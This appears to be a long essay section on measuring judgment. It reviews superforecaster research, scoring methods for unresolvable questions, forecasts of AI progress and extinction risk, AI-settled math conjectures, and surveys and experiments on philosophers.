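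Superforecasters' ability scores were good but not extraordinary. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project's ordinary forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 70% of the public, and superforecasters higher than about 80%. Those percentiles correspond to IQs of about 108 and 113. The figure for ordinary forecasters looks low for people who match MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so both percentiles are best treated as rough. Still, the gap between the average member of the public and ordinary forecasters was larger than the gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, which suggests that intelligence affected who entered the tournament more than who did best in it.

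Other reasoning tests show similarly small gaps. Yagudin and colleagues describe a task where people choose which pieces of information they need to test a hypothesis. Most people forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Superforecasters picked a correct pair 41% of the time, compared with 36% for other forecasters and 32% for undergraduates.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

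A popular claim is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts had access to secret information. It goes back at least to a 2013 column by David Ignatius in the Washington Post. Yagudin and colleagues put the lead at 10%, based on a comparison of two prediction markets, one of top forecasters and one of intelligence staff. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, which reviews the project's history, confirms that intelligence staff with access to top-secret material traded in classified markets of this kind.

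AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the team made its official forecasts by combining many people's forecasts and then extremizing them, which means moving the result closer to 0% or 100%, rather than by using market prices. Extremizing helps because each person has only part of the available information, so the plain average is too cautious. Part of any lead these forecasts have over the analysts' market therefore comes from the statistics and not from the forecasters' judgment.

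A 10% lead in Brier score is also a small difference in probability. If the analysts' Brier score on a yes-or-no question were .20, they would have given the right answer a probability of 68%. An improvement of 10% would raise that to 70%, and an improvement of 30% would raise it to about 74%. The comparison is also between people selected from thousands for their accuracy and analysts whom agencies had hired for other reasons. The most accurate 2% of the analysts might have done as well. Access to secrets did not put the analysts ahead, which is still striking, but this is little evidence on whether judgment differs from intelligence, because nobody has published the analysts' test scores.

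### Ability tests against track records

IARPA ran a second tournament in 2018 and 2019. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used it to compare two ways of finding good forecasters early: giving them tests before they start and looking at their past accuracy. The first season had 326 active volunteers. The second had 547 paid online workers, only 11% of whom had a bachelor's degree. The researchers built their predictions on earlier questions and checked them on later ones:

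| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with later accuracy, volunteers | Correlation with later accuracy, paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability, thinking style and knowledge | .22 | .21 |
| Past accuracy | .28 to .41 | .48 to .55 |
| Both | .30 to .39 | .48 to .54 |

The ranges come from three ways of scoring past accuracy, the better of which adjusted for each question's difficulty and how close it was to its deadline. Tests were useful at first, when there was no track record. Once about 20 questions had closed, past performance (accuracy and how active people had been) predicted better, and eventually the tests added almost nothing to it.

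We can use these figures to run a version of the test for a skill beyond *g*. Among the paid workers, the best ability test, which asked people to complete number series, correlated with accuracy at .30. If that test correlates with *g* at a typical .63, then accuracy correlates with *g* at about .48. If *g* were the only lasting influence on accuracy, past and future accuracy should correlate at .48 × .48, or .23. The actual correlation was .55, so something besides *g* also carried over from one set of questions to the next, and it influenced accuracy more than *g* did.

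That something could be good judgment, but it could also be an interest in world news, patience, or familiarity with the scoring rule. On questions about the news, a person who reads it every day will beat a more thoughtful person who doesn't. Himmelstein and colleagues found that until about 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did.

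### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, later reported much higher correlations between ability tests and forecasting accuracy. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), Merkle, Petrov and colleagues gave a battery of tests with 20 scores to 170 people, and then to another 1,194. Overall performance on the battery correlated with accuracy at about .70 in the first group and .67 in the second. A selection of the tests that took 17 minutes instead of 103 still correlated with accuracy at .61.

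One of the most informative tests measured ratio bias, the tendency to prefer a bowl with more winning balls even when the odds of winning are lower. Others were Raven's matrices, the Cognitive Reflection Test, and a task in which people revise a probability in light of new evidence. Several of these are similar to problems that Stanovich and colleagues included in the CART. Performance on such problems predicts how well people judge real events, whether or not the CART measures something other than intelligence, as Stanovich and colleagues claim.

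A wider range of ability probably explains part of the jump from about .20 to about .70, but not all of it. The paid workers in Himmelstein's second season were not an elite group either, yet no single test there did better than .30, while one ratio bias test in Merkle's study exceeded .50. The type of question may matter more. Merkle's questions all asked for the future value of a time series, such as a price or a rate, and participants answered by giving a range of numbers with probabilities attached. This is much closer to a number-series test than predicting the fate of Assad is. Careless participants could also have inflated the correlation, since someone who clicks through the tests without reading will probably forecast badly too. Consistent with this, both Merkle and colleagues and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant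 in the original project, note that the tests are better at picking out poor forecasters than at separating good ones from the best.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the main paper from the same project, describes a finished one-hour test that accounts for 75% of the variance in accuracy. The test includes real forecasting questions, so the figure partly reflects how well performance on some forecasting questions predicts performance on others. Telling the Future reported that in an earlier version, the cognitive tasks alone accounted for about 40% of the variance and the full test for more than 60%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also reports that sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities predict accuracy after controlling for traditional measures of intelligence. Westfall and Yarkoni's warning about imperfect controls applies here, but it is plausible that a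 person who has learned to start from base rates forecasts better than an equally clever person who hasn't.

Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile. The other third did not, even though their records placed them among the best forecasters in the world. A test like this is therefore useful for first screening people for good judgment, but it is a poor substitute for a forecasting record.

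### Whether the skill carries over to other subjects

Within politics and economics, accuracy transfers from one kind of question to another. Mellers and colleagues sorted their questions by region, length and answer format, and found that people who were accurate on one kind tended to be accurate on the others. For each way of sorting, a single factor captured much of the variation. Among Tetlock's experts, performance inside their specialty correlated with performance outside it, at .39 for calibration and .31 for discrimination. These moderate correlations suggest that some of the skill doesn't depend on knowing the subject.

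Some signs of the skill also appear in what people write. Atanasov and Himmelstein review two studies of forecasters' explanations of their predictions. Forecasters who mentioned comparable past cases were more accurate (*r* = .18 and .32), as were those who weighed opposing considerations (.20 and .28). Forecasters who scored well on an 18-item test of the logical consistency of their probability judgments were also more accurate (.50). These results are encouraging for research on open conceptual questions, where quality of argument and consistency are among the few things anyone can observe. Bob's habit of considering how a utilitarian would reply to his trolley objection may be the same one that helps forecasters.

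However, the strongest predictor of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project was updating, which depends on news, and there will be no news about whether utilitarianism is true. A person could therefore be an outstanding forecaster because of habits that don't apply to philosophy. To test this, researchers would have to give philosophical arguments to people with known forecasting records and see whether the more accurate forecasters judge the arguments better.

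### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are a useful test of whether forecasting skill transfers to new kinds of questions, because they can be scored but differ greatly from the questions on which superforecasters earned their title. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Nearly every group had expected too little progress, especially superforecasters and the public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

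The size of the error varied. Superforecasters moderately underestimated revenue. They had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Technical progress surprised people more. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the top score reached 94% by September.

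Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a survey with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. So people who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey can predict some of its progress a year ahead.

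The most damaging part of Todd's result is that superforecasters apparently didn't beat the public, as they should have if they had a general skill of judgment. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that even a genius can't predict a sports game well, because the outcome depends heavily on chance, but that a sufficiently intelligent person who understood the technology might be able to work out a great deal about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Ability should help more than usual on questions like that, which makes the result harder to explain.

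One defense of the superforecasters is that their failures weren't independent. Dozens of questions about AI revenue, benchmarks and capabilities all depend on how fast the underlying technology improves, so a person who got that wrong would miss in the same direction on nearly all of them. A record on 199 varied political events is much better evidence of someone's skill than a record on 199 questions about AI. Another defense is that superforecasters owe much of their usual advantage to teamwork and regular updating, and a one-time forecast about events a year or more away gives them little chance to use either.

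The experts' success is also hard to interpret, because people who choose to work on AI may be more inclined to expect fast progress. In a period of fast progress, anyone with that inclination will score well, whether or not they understand the subject. The company leaders, who have even stronger reasons for optimism, overestimated progress. Discrimination, the ability to tell in advance which benchmarks AI would improve on quickly and which slowly, would be a better test than average error. If the AI experts could do this, they knew something that superforecasters didn't. If they simply gave higher forecasts for everything, their success may reflect enthusiasm more than judgment.

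Even with these allowances, Todd's scoring makes it hard to believe that a good record in geopolitical forecasting shows good judgment on every subject. Habits such as starting from past cases served superforecasters well where the future mostly resembled the past, but they had no reliable way of knowing when it no longer did. Evans and Stanovich made the same point about intuition in hostile environments. Someone who moves from forecasting to philosophy runs the same risk, and no later result will reveal the mistake.

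## Scoring judgment when the answer comes late or never

Nobody can compute a Brier score for a forecast about the year 2100 until then, or for a view about utilitarianism at all. Researchers have therefore developed ways to score an answer without knowing the truth, by comparing it with other people's answers or with other things the same person has said. Each method rewards true answers only under certain assumptions, and all of them work poorly when everyone makes the same mistake.

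### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with good forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

They illustrate the incentives with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Suppose Jonas, Kira and Leo each get a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Any of these answers would be stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Jonas and Kira know that Leo always does the careful work, and that the same work would lead them to the same number, their best strategy is to do it too.

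The method rewards truth if people expect the others to try hard, and if trying hard leads toward the truth. It doesn't reward knowledge that nobody else has. If Kira finds good evidence for 2 billion and expects the other team to miss it, she will score higher by saying 500 million. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. This helps with obscure facts, but if shared training gives the team a blind spot, its members' chances of finding the evidence would not be independent.

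To test the method on questions whose answers could be checked, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median errors 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the lottery group's average error. The lottery group's median error was also 0.34 standard deviations below that average, because a few very inaccurate forecasts raised it. The group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy on a second measure, which also covered how well people expressed their uncertainty.

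This shows that people will work hard to predict a panel they believe is accurate. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so everyone had an incentive, at least indirectly, to forecast actual oil prices and case counts accurately. A panel on utilitarianism would have no comparable outcomes to predict.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 pandemic policies would save. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies correlated at .83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning only gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' favorite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

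The same people also forecast total deaths, which did have an answer. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Agreement between independent teams therefore didn't prevent a large error in the same direction. Seven of the 19 people who completed a survey afterward also admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than exactly what they believed, though the differences were small.

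*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) extends the idea from probabilities to arguments by testing how well forecasters predict one another's ratings of an explanation's insightfulness. The same test would be easy to try on philosophical arguments. But if the scores correlated with intelligence, the correlation might only show that intelligent people are good at predicting their colleagues' opinions.

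### Surprisingly popular answers

Majority opinion is a poor guide when most people share a misconception. Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but many people think the capital is Philadelphia because it is the state's largest city. In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer when the majority is wrong. They asked people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer, then picked the answer that was more popular than predicted.

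Suppose that 90 out of 100 people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 would say yes if it weren't. Everyone knows these two figures, starts at even odds and treats their own hunch as evidence. By Bayes's rule, people whose hunch is yes become 58% confident that Philadelphia is the capital, and people whose hunch is no become 22% confident. Each person predicts the number of yes votes by averaging 90 and 65, weighted by that confidence, so the first group predicts about 80 and the second about 71. On average, people expect about 77 yes votes and 23 no votes. The actual votes are 65 yes and 35 no. Because "no" gets more votes than people expected, it is the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct.

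As the example shows, the method works because every prediction falls between the actual vote and the vote if the answer were different, so the true answer always gets more votes than people predict. Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

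The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, uses the same information to score individuals:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{share who gave your answer}}{\text{average predicted share for it}} + \sum_{\text{answers}} \text{actual share} \times \ln\frac{\text{your predicted share}}{\text{actual share}}$$

The average here is a geometric mean. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than predicted, and the second penalizes inaccurate predictions of the vote. In the Philadelphia example, everyone who votes no scores about +0.42 and everyone who votes yes scores about −0.23.

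The serum is designed to reward honesty, not accuracy. People's own opinions are evidence about what others think, so those who hold an opinion should expect it to be more common than the average person predicts. If there are many respondents and they start from the same background beliefs, each can expect to score best by answering honestly, as long as the others do too. A 2017 study by Frank and others, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that the method made people more honest in online surveys, but an honest answer to a philosophical question can still be badly reasoned.

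Neither technique can correct an error that everyone makes and expects everyone else to make. If all 100 people say Philadelphia and predict that the others will too, no answer is surprisingly popular. The assumptions are also hard to satisfy on open conceptual questions. To use the method on utilitarianism, people would have to know how opinion would divide if the theory were true and if it were false. Nobody knows this, and opinion might divide the same way in both cases. If 35% of philosophers held a view and their colleagues had predicted 23%, the view would be surprisingly popular, but perhaps only because its supporters keep quiet.

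### Consistency of a person's own probabilities

Researchers can also look for contradictions among one person's answers. Suppose Mona thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, but only a 6% chance that humanity will die out by then for any reason at all. The second probability can't be lower than the first. Raising one and lowering the other until both are 8% would improve Mona's total squared error whatever happens:

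| What happens by 2100 | Mona's error | Error with 8% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | .0136 | .0128 |
| AI wipes out humanity | 1.6936 | 1.6928 |
| Something else wipes out humanity | .8936 | .8528 |

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone with inconsistent probabilities could have chosen consistent ones that would score better in every possible outcome. An inconsistency is therefore a definite mistake, even on a question that will never resolve.

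Forecasting research somewhat supports the assumption that more consistent people also have better judgment. Accuracy correlated at .50 with scores on the 18-item consistency test described in the previous section. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues corrected inconsistencies in forecasters' probabilities and gave more weight to the forecasters who had been more consistent. Together these steps improved on simple averages by up to 30%. But some of the link between consistency and accuracy probably reflects carelessness and numeracy. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 people for logically impossible forecasts, such as giving a 5% chance that the number of cases would fall below one figure and a 25% chance that it would fall below a lower one.

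Mona would pass the check whether she gave 0.1% for both probabilities or 50% for both, just as the dogmatist with a consistent but absurd worldview would pass. If everyone in a community had inherited the same mistake, they would all get a perfect score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people could resolve a disagreement through argument when no event would resolve it for decades. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They deliberated in four stages and were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

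The two groups disagreed a great deal about the long run, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In the institute's report on the tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

At least one group must have been far from the best estimate, and nobody could say which. The superforecasters had better records, but those records came from questions about the next year or so. The experts knew more about the threats, but people who worry about a threat are more likely to make a career of studying it.

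In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much toward the other. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Part of the dispute was about timing, since the groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm of some kind within a thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%.

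By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individuals in both failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

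Superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered only 2.3% likely. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The tendency to expect less change could also explain superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, even if neither group has better judgment.

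The institute also checked whether people who had been more accurate so far held different views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So nobody can currently use these short-run results to decide whose view of 2100 to trust.

A weak relationship could still exist. The participants were a select group who differed little in accuracy, and 38 questions on a few related topics measure accuracy only roughly. If the underlying correlation were .20 and the accuracy scores had a reliability of .50, the observed correlation would average about .14, which a sample of 169 can't reliably distinguish from zero. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. If people who predicted fast AI progress had also worried more about AI, both responses might reflect one belief about AI rather than good judgment on two subjects.

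### Mathematical conjectures that experts had bet on

Mathematics now offers some cases where experts held opinions on an open question for decades and then learned the answer. In October and November 2026 AI systems settled many such questions within a few weeks. Two of them concern the fastest way to do a calculation:

- **Integer multiplication.** The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. Since 2019 mathematicians have had a method that takes about *n* log *n* steps.
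- **Matrix multiplication.** A matrix is a square grid of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and the exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries to write down.

A third, the Unique Games Conjecture, is roughly the claim that for a problem about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The table compares earlier opinion with the results for these and three other questions.

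| Question | Earlier expert opinion | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Riemann thought it "very probable" in 1859 | Yes |
| Does randomness add power to computation with very little memory? | No, with little doubt | No |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Divided | Yes |
| Is *n* log *n* the best possible for integer multiplication? | Yes, widely believed | No |
| Is the exponent of matrix multiplication 2? | Yes, some very confident | No, it is 9/4 |
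| Can a quantum computer with the right classical look-up table efficiently carry out any quantum operation? | No, most thought | Yes |

Riemann's remark appears in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The opinions on randomness and quantum operations come from *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), where Aaronson also reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though many of her colleagues did. Years earlier, Aaronson had written in *Subhash Khot’s prizewinning research* that there was "no firm consensus" about the conjecture.

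The experts' record in the table is mediocre, but surprises attract more comment than expected results. Harvey (2026) wrote in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of OpenAI's October results, unlike the one on multiplication, "were at least supposed to be true". People also like to record their own successes. After AI proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, Aaronson (2026) joked in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that readers should listen to him more in future. A fair test would need many experts to write down probabilities in advance for a fixed list of questions.

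Some of the failed beliefs rested on little more than elegance and a lack of counterexamples. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Bill Gasarch observes that people readily take a "pretty" bound for the best possible one. For multiplication, *n* log *n* was pretty but turned out not to be optimal. Before that, people had believed for millennia that the school method of multiplying was the fastest, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960 (Murtagh, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, 2026). Prettiness does have some value as evidence. In October Gasarch considered 9/4 a plausible final exponent for matrix multiplication partly because it was pretty, and a month later OpenAI proved that it was final.

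Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" over the decades that the exponent was 2. He was skeptical because he saw no strong argument for it, though he had no strong argument against it either. His skepticism is a good example of judgment on a question nobody could yet answer, and reciprocal scoring would have penalized it. Suppose the median expert had given a 95% chance that the exponent was 2, and a skeptic had said 50%. The skeptic would have lost money for being 45 points from the median, while anyone who copied the consensus would have won the full prize. Once the proof appeared, the Brier scores would have been .50 for the skeptic and 1.81 for the consensus. The other methods would not have detected the error either, because the experts' beliefs were consistent and there may have been no surprisingly popular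 answer.

Agreement can also look stronger than it is. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, by Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, presents Gasarch's polls on P versus NP. The share of respondents who thought that P and NP differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. But in 2002, 22% said they didn't know, an answer the 2019 poll didn't offer. Among respondents who chose a side, the shares were 87%, 91% and 88%, so opinion had barely moved. The overall share rose mostly because fewer people said they didn't know.

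Mathematicians' hunches, like philosophers' opinions, go beyond what anyone can demonstrate, and highly intelligent people can share a hunch for decades and be wrong. But mathematicians can check special cases, and they see other conjectures proved or refuted, which gives them some idea of how far to trust their instincts. They also get partial results that everyone accepts. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had believed that the Unique Games Conjecture was false, but concluded in 2018 that it was probably true after other researchers proved a weaker version. A utilitarian who reads a strong new objection has no such agreed result to go on, because utilitarians and their critics can disagree about whether the objection works at all.

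## Surveys and experiments on philosophers

Philosophers work on open conceptual questions for a living, and most of them did well on hard exams to get the job. If intelligence and practice were enough to reach the right answers, philosophers' opinions should be converging. Surveys show whether they are, and experiments show whether philosophers are better than other people at ignoring things that shouldn't affect their answers.

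### What philosophers believe

In October 2020 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers emailed the PhilPapers survey to 7,685 philosophers, about 80% of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten from a further list of 60. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned toward each answer. "Other" includes people who were undecided or thought the question unclear.

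| Question | Answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | No 67%, yes 19% | 14% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine what they do 59%; yes, but only if they don't 19%; no 11% | 11% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% | 16% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes 62%, no 26% | 12% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes 39%, take one 31% | 30% |

Newcomb's problem comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. One-boxers point out that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million. Two-boxers reply that the million is already there or it isn't, so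 taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Philosophers have debated the problem for more than 50 years, although both arguments take about a minute to understand.

Philosophers are just as divided on ethics. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, got 37%, deontology, which starts from duties, got 32%, and consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, got 31%. Some respondents chose more than one. Respondents agreed more on a few questions. For example, 80% said that the external world exists and we can know about it, and 82% said that abortion in the first trimester is permissible.

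Most of the people who received the survey didn't complete it. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge) were more likely to respond, but when Bourget and Chalmers adjusted for this, few results changed by more than three percentage points. The adjustment can't correct for traits they had no data on, such as a tendency to take sides.

Bourget and Chalmers had run a smaller survey in 2009, so they could check whether opinion was converging. At comparable departments, the largest shift in 11 years was 7.5 points, on whether the meaning of "know" depends on context. Some shifts were toward the majority view and others toward a minority view. Among people who took both surveys, most shifts were under two points. These net figures would not capture changes of mind that cancelled out, but they show no sign that philosophers are moving toward a common answer.

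### Why specialists disagree with everyone else

One response is to trust the specialists on each question. On some questions, they lean heavily one way. The next table leaves out everyone who gave an "other" answer.

| Specialists | View | Specialists who hold it | Other philosophers who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers of religion | God exists | 78% | 17% |
| Decision theorists | Take both boxes | 77% | 54% |
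| Philosophers of art | Aesthetic value is objective | 75% | 53% |
| Epistemologists | The meaning of "know" depends on context | 50% | 71% |
| Ethicists | Push the man off the footbridge to save five | 24% | 29% |

Specialists may hold these views because of what they learned, or they may have chosen the specialty because of views they already held. The second explanation is more likely in the philosophy of religion, since someone who thinks that God doesn't exist has less reason to spend a career on the subject. The survey's totals imply that theists were roughly 12 times as likely as atheists to specialize in it.

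Selection seems less likely for Newcomb's problem, because few students have strong views on it before they study decision theory. But for selection to explain the specialists' answers, two-boxers would only have to be about three times as likely as one-boxers to specialize in decision theory. Students who find the two-boxers' style of argument natural might enjoy the subject more, and one-boxers might find it harder to publish in a field where most people disagree with them.

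Even if training explains the whole gap, it might have improved students' judgment or just passed on their teachers' opinions. Researchers could tell these apart by checking whether trained people are right more often, but open questions have no answer key to check against. Specialists' conclusions are therefore a poor standard for scoring anyone else. For example, a test would mark down atheists if its answer key came from philosophers of religion, but theists if it came from all philosophers.

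### The argument from disagreement

If 60% of a group hold a view and 40% deny it, at most 60% of the group are right. Disagreement limits average accuracy over several questions in the same way. Among philosophers who chose one of the listed answers, 78% chose the most popular answer on God, 66% on free will, 62% on the mind, 70% on moral facts and 56% on Newcomb's problem. The average philosopher who took sides would be right on about 66% of these questions if the most popular answer were always right, and on 29% if the least popular answer were always right. Someone who answered at random would be right on 47% on average.

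So able experts can't all be reliable in their conclusions on these questions, and on average they might do worse than chance. A minority of philosophers could still be right about nearly everything, but a survey of opinions can't identify them.

Answers to the five questions are also correlated, so the questions are not five separate tests. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely to think free will is incompatible with determinism (*r* = .45) and much less likely to think the mind is physical (*r* = −.52). Someone who is wrong about God is therefore probably wrong about several other questions too, just as a forecaster who misjudged the speed of AI progress was wrong on dozens of questions.

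A divided profession could still have a trustworthy majority, but the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 argument for trusting majorities doesn't apply to philosophers. He showed that a large group's majority is almost certain to be right if each person has a better than even chance of being right and their errors are independent. With 1,000 people who each have a 60% chance, the majority would practically never be wrong. Philosophers' errors aren't independent, because they read the same books and learn from the same teachers, and nobody knows whether their individual chances are better than even.

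A more promising reply is that philosophers may disagree about conclusions while agreeing about arguments. Suppose Nils and Olga both think that the arguments they have read should triple anyone's odds on utilitarianism. Nils's confidence in the theory rises from 60% to 82%, and Olga's from 15% to 35%. A survey would put them on opposite sides, although they agree about how strong the arguments are.

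In 2017 the philosopher Bryan Frances argued that philosophers agree a great deal about such things as what counts as a reason for or against a view. If he is right, researchers could measure how well people judge arguments even where experts are split on the conclusion. But this would leave out part of good judgment, which is having reasonable starting points. Nils and Olga's starting points are opinions on an open question, and at least one of those opinions may be unreasonable.

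Most philosophers don't regard disagreement as a sign that someone has reasoned badly. In the survey, 70% said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% said they can't. Philosophers have a reason to favor this view, since they often disagree with their colleagues, but it may be right.

### Progress on big and small questions

Another reply is that the survey covers the questions on which agreement is least likely. Chalmers's 2015 paper *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* argues that philosophers haven't converged on the big questions of their field the way mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. His explanation is that a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without much difficulty, so new arguments tend to make the disagreement more sophisticated instead of ending it. Chalmers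 accepts that philosophers make progress in other ways, such as by drawing better distinctions.

If he is right, philosophers disagree partly because the available arguments are weak. Two people with excellent judgment could read the same inconclusive arguments and both keep their original views. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar, a critic of this pessimism, argued in 2017 that philosophers have solved many problems and then moved on to new ones with the same names. "The mind–body problem" can look permanently unsolved because each generation uses the term for whatever is left to explain.

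On either account, disagreement about the hardest questions is weak evidence about whether philosophers can settle easier ones. The standard example of a smaller question they have settled is whether knowledge is just justified true belief. Suppose a clock stopped exactly 12 hours ago, and someone glances at it and correctly concludes that it is three o'clock. The belief is true and the person had a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say the person didn't know the time. Edmund Gettier made this kind of objection famous in 1963, and textbooks usually treat it as decisive.

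In 2020, however, 24% of the philosophers who answered the question still accepted or leaned toward the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Among epistemologists who chose a listed answer, the figure was 20%. Some of them may have had a stricter standard of justification in mind, which a belief based on the stopped clock wouldn't meet. Even so, there is less agreement than the textbooks suggest. Experts may agree more on easier conceptual questions, but researchers would need to check.

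### Does expertise protect against order and wording?

Surveys can't show whether the philosophers on either side reasoned badly. Experimenters can look for errors more directly by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and seeing whether the answers change. Like a check for inconsistent probabilities, this test doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

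Psychologists had found many irrelevant influences on ordinary people's moral intuitions. Defenders of traditional philosophy replied with the expertise defense, which holds that philosophers' training makes their intuitions more reliable. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that its supporters often compare philosophy to mathematics or physics, where the public's mistakes are no reason to doubt the experts. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defense requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and less subject to irrelevant influences.

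The best-known tests use two versions of the trolley problem. In Push, someone can save five people by pushing one person in front of the trolley. In Switch, someone can save the five by diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented such pairs in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who see Push first tend to call both actions bad, while people who see Switch first tend to approve of Switch and still reject Push. Among the philosophers, 73% rated the two cases as morally equivalent when Push came first, compared with 54% when Switch came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups.

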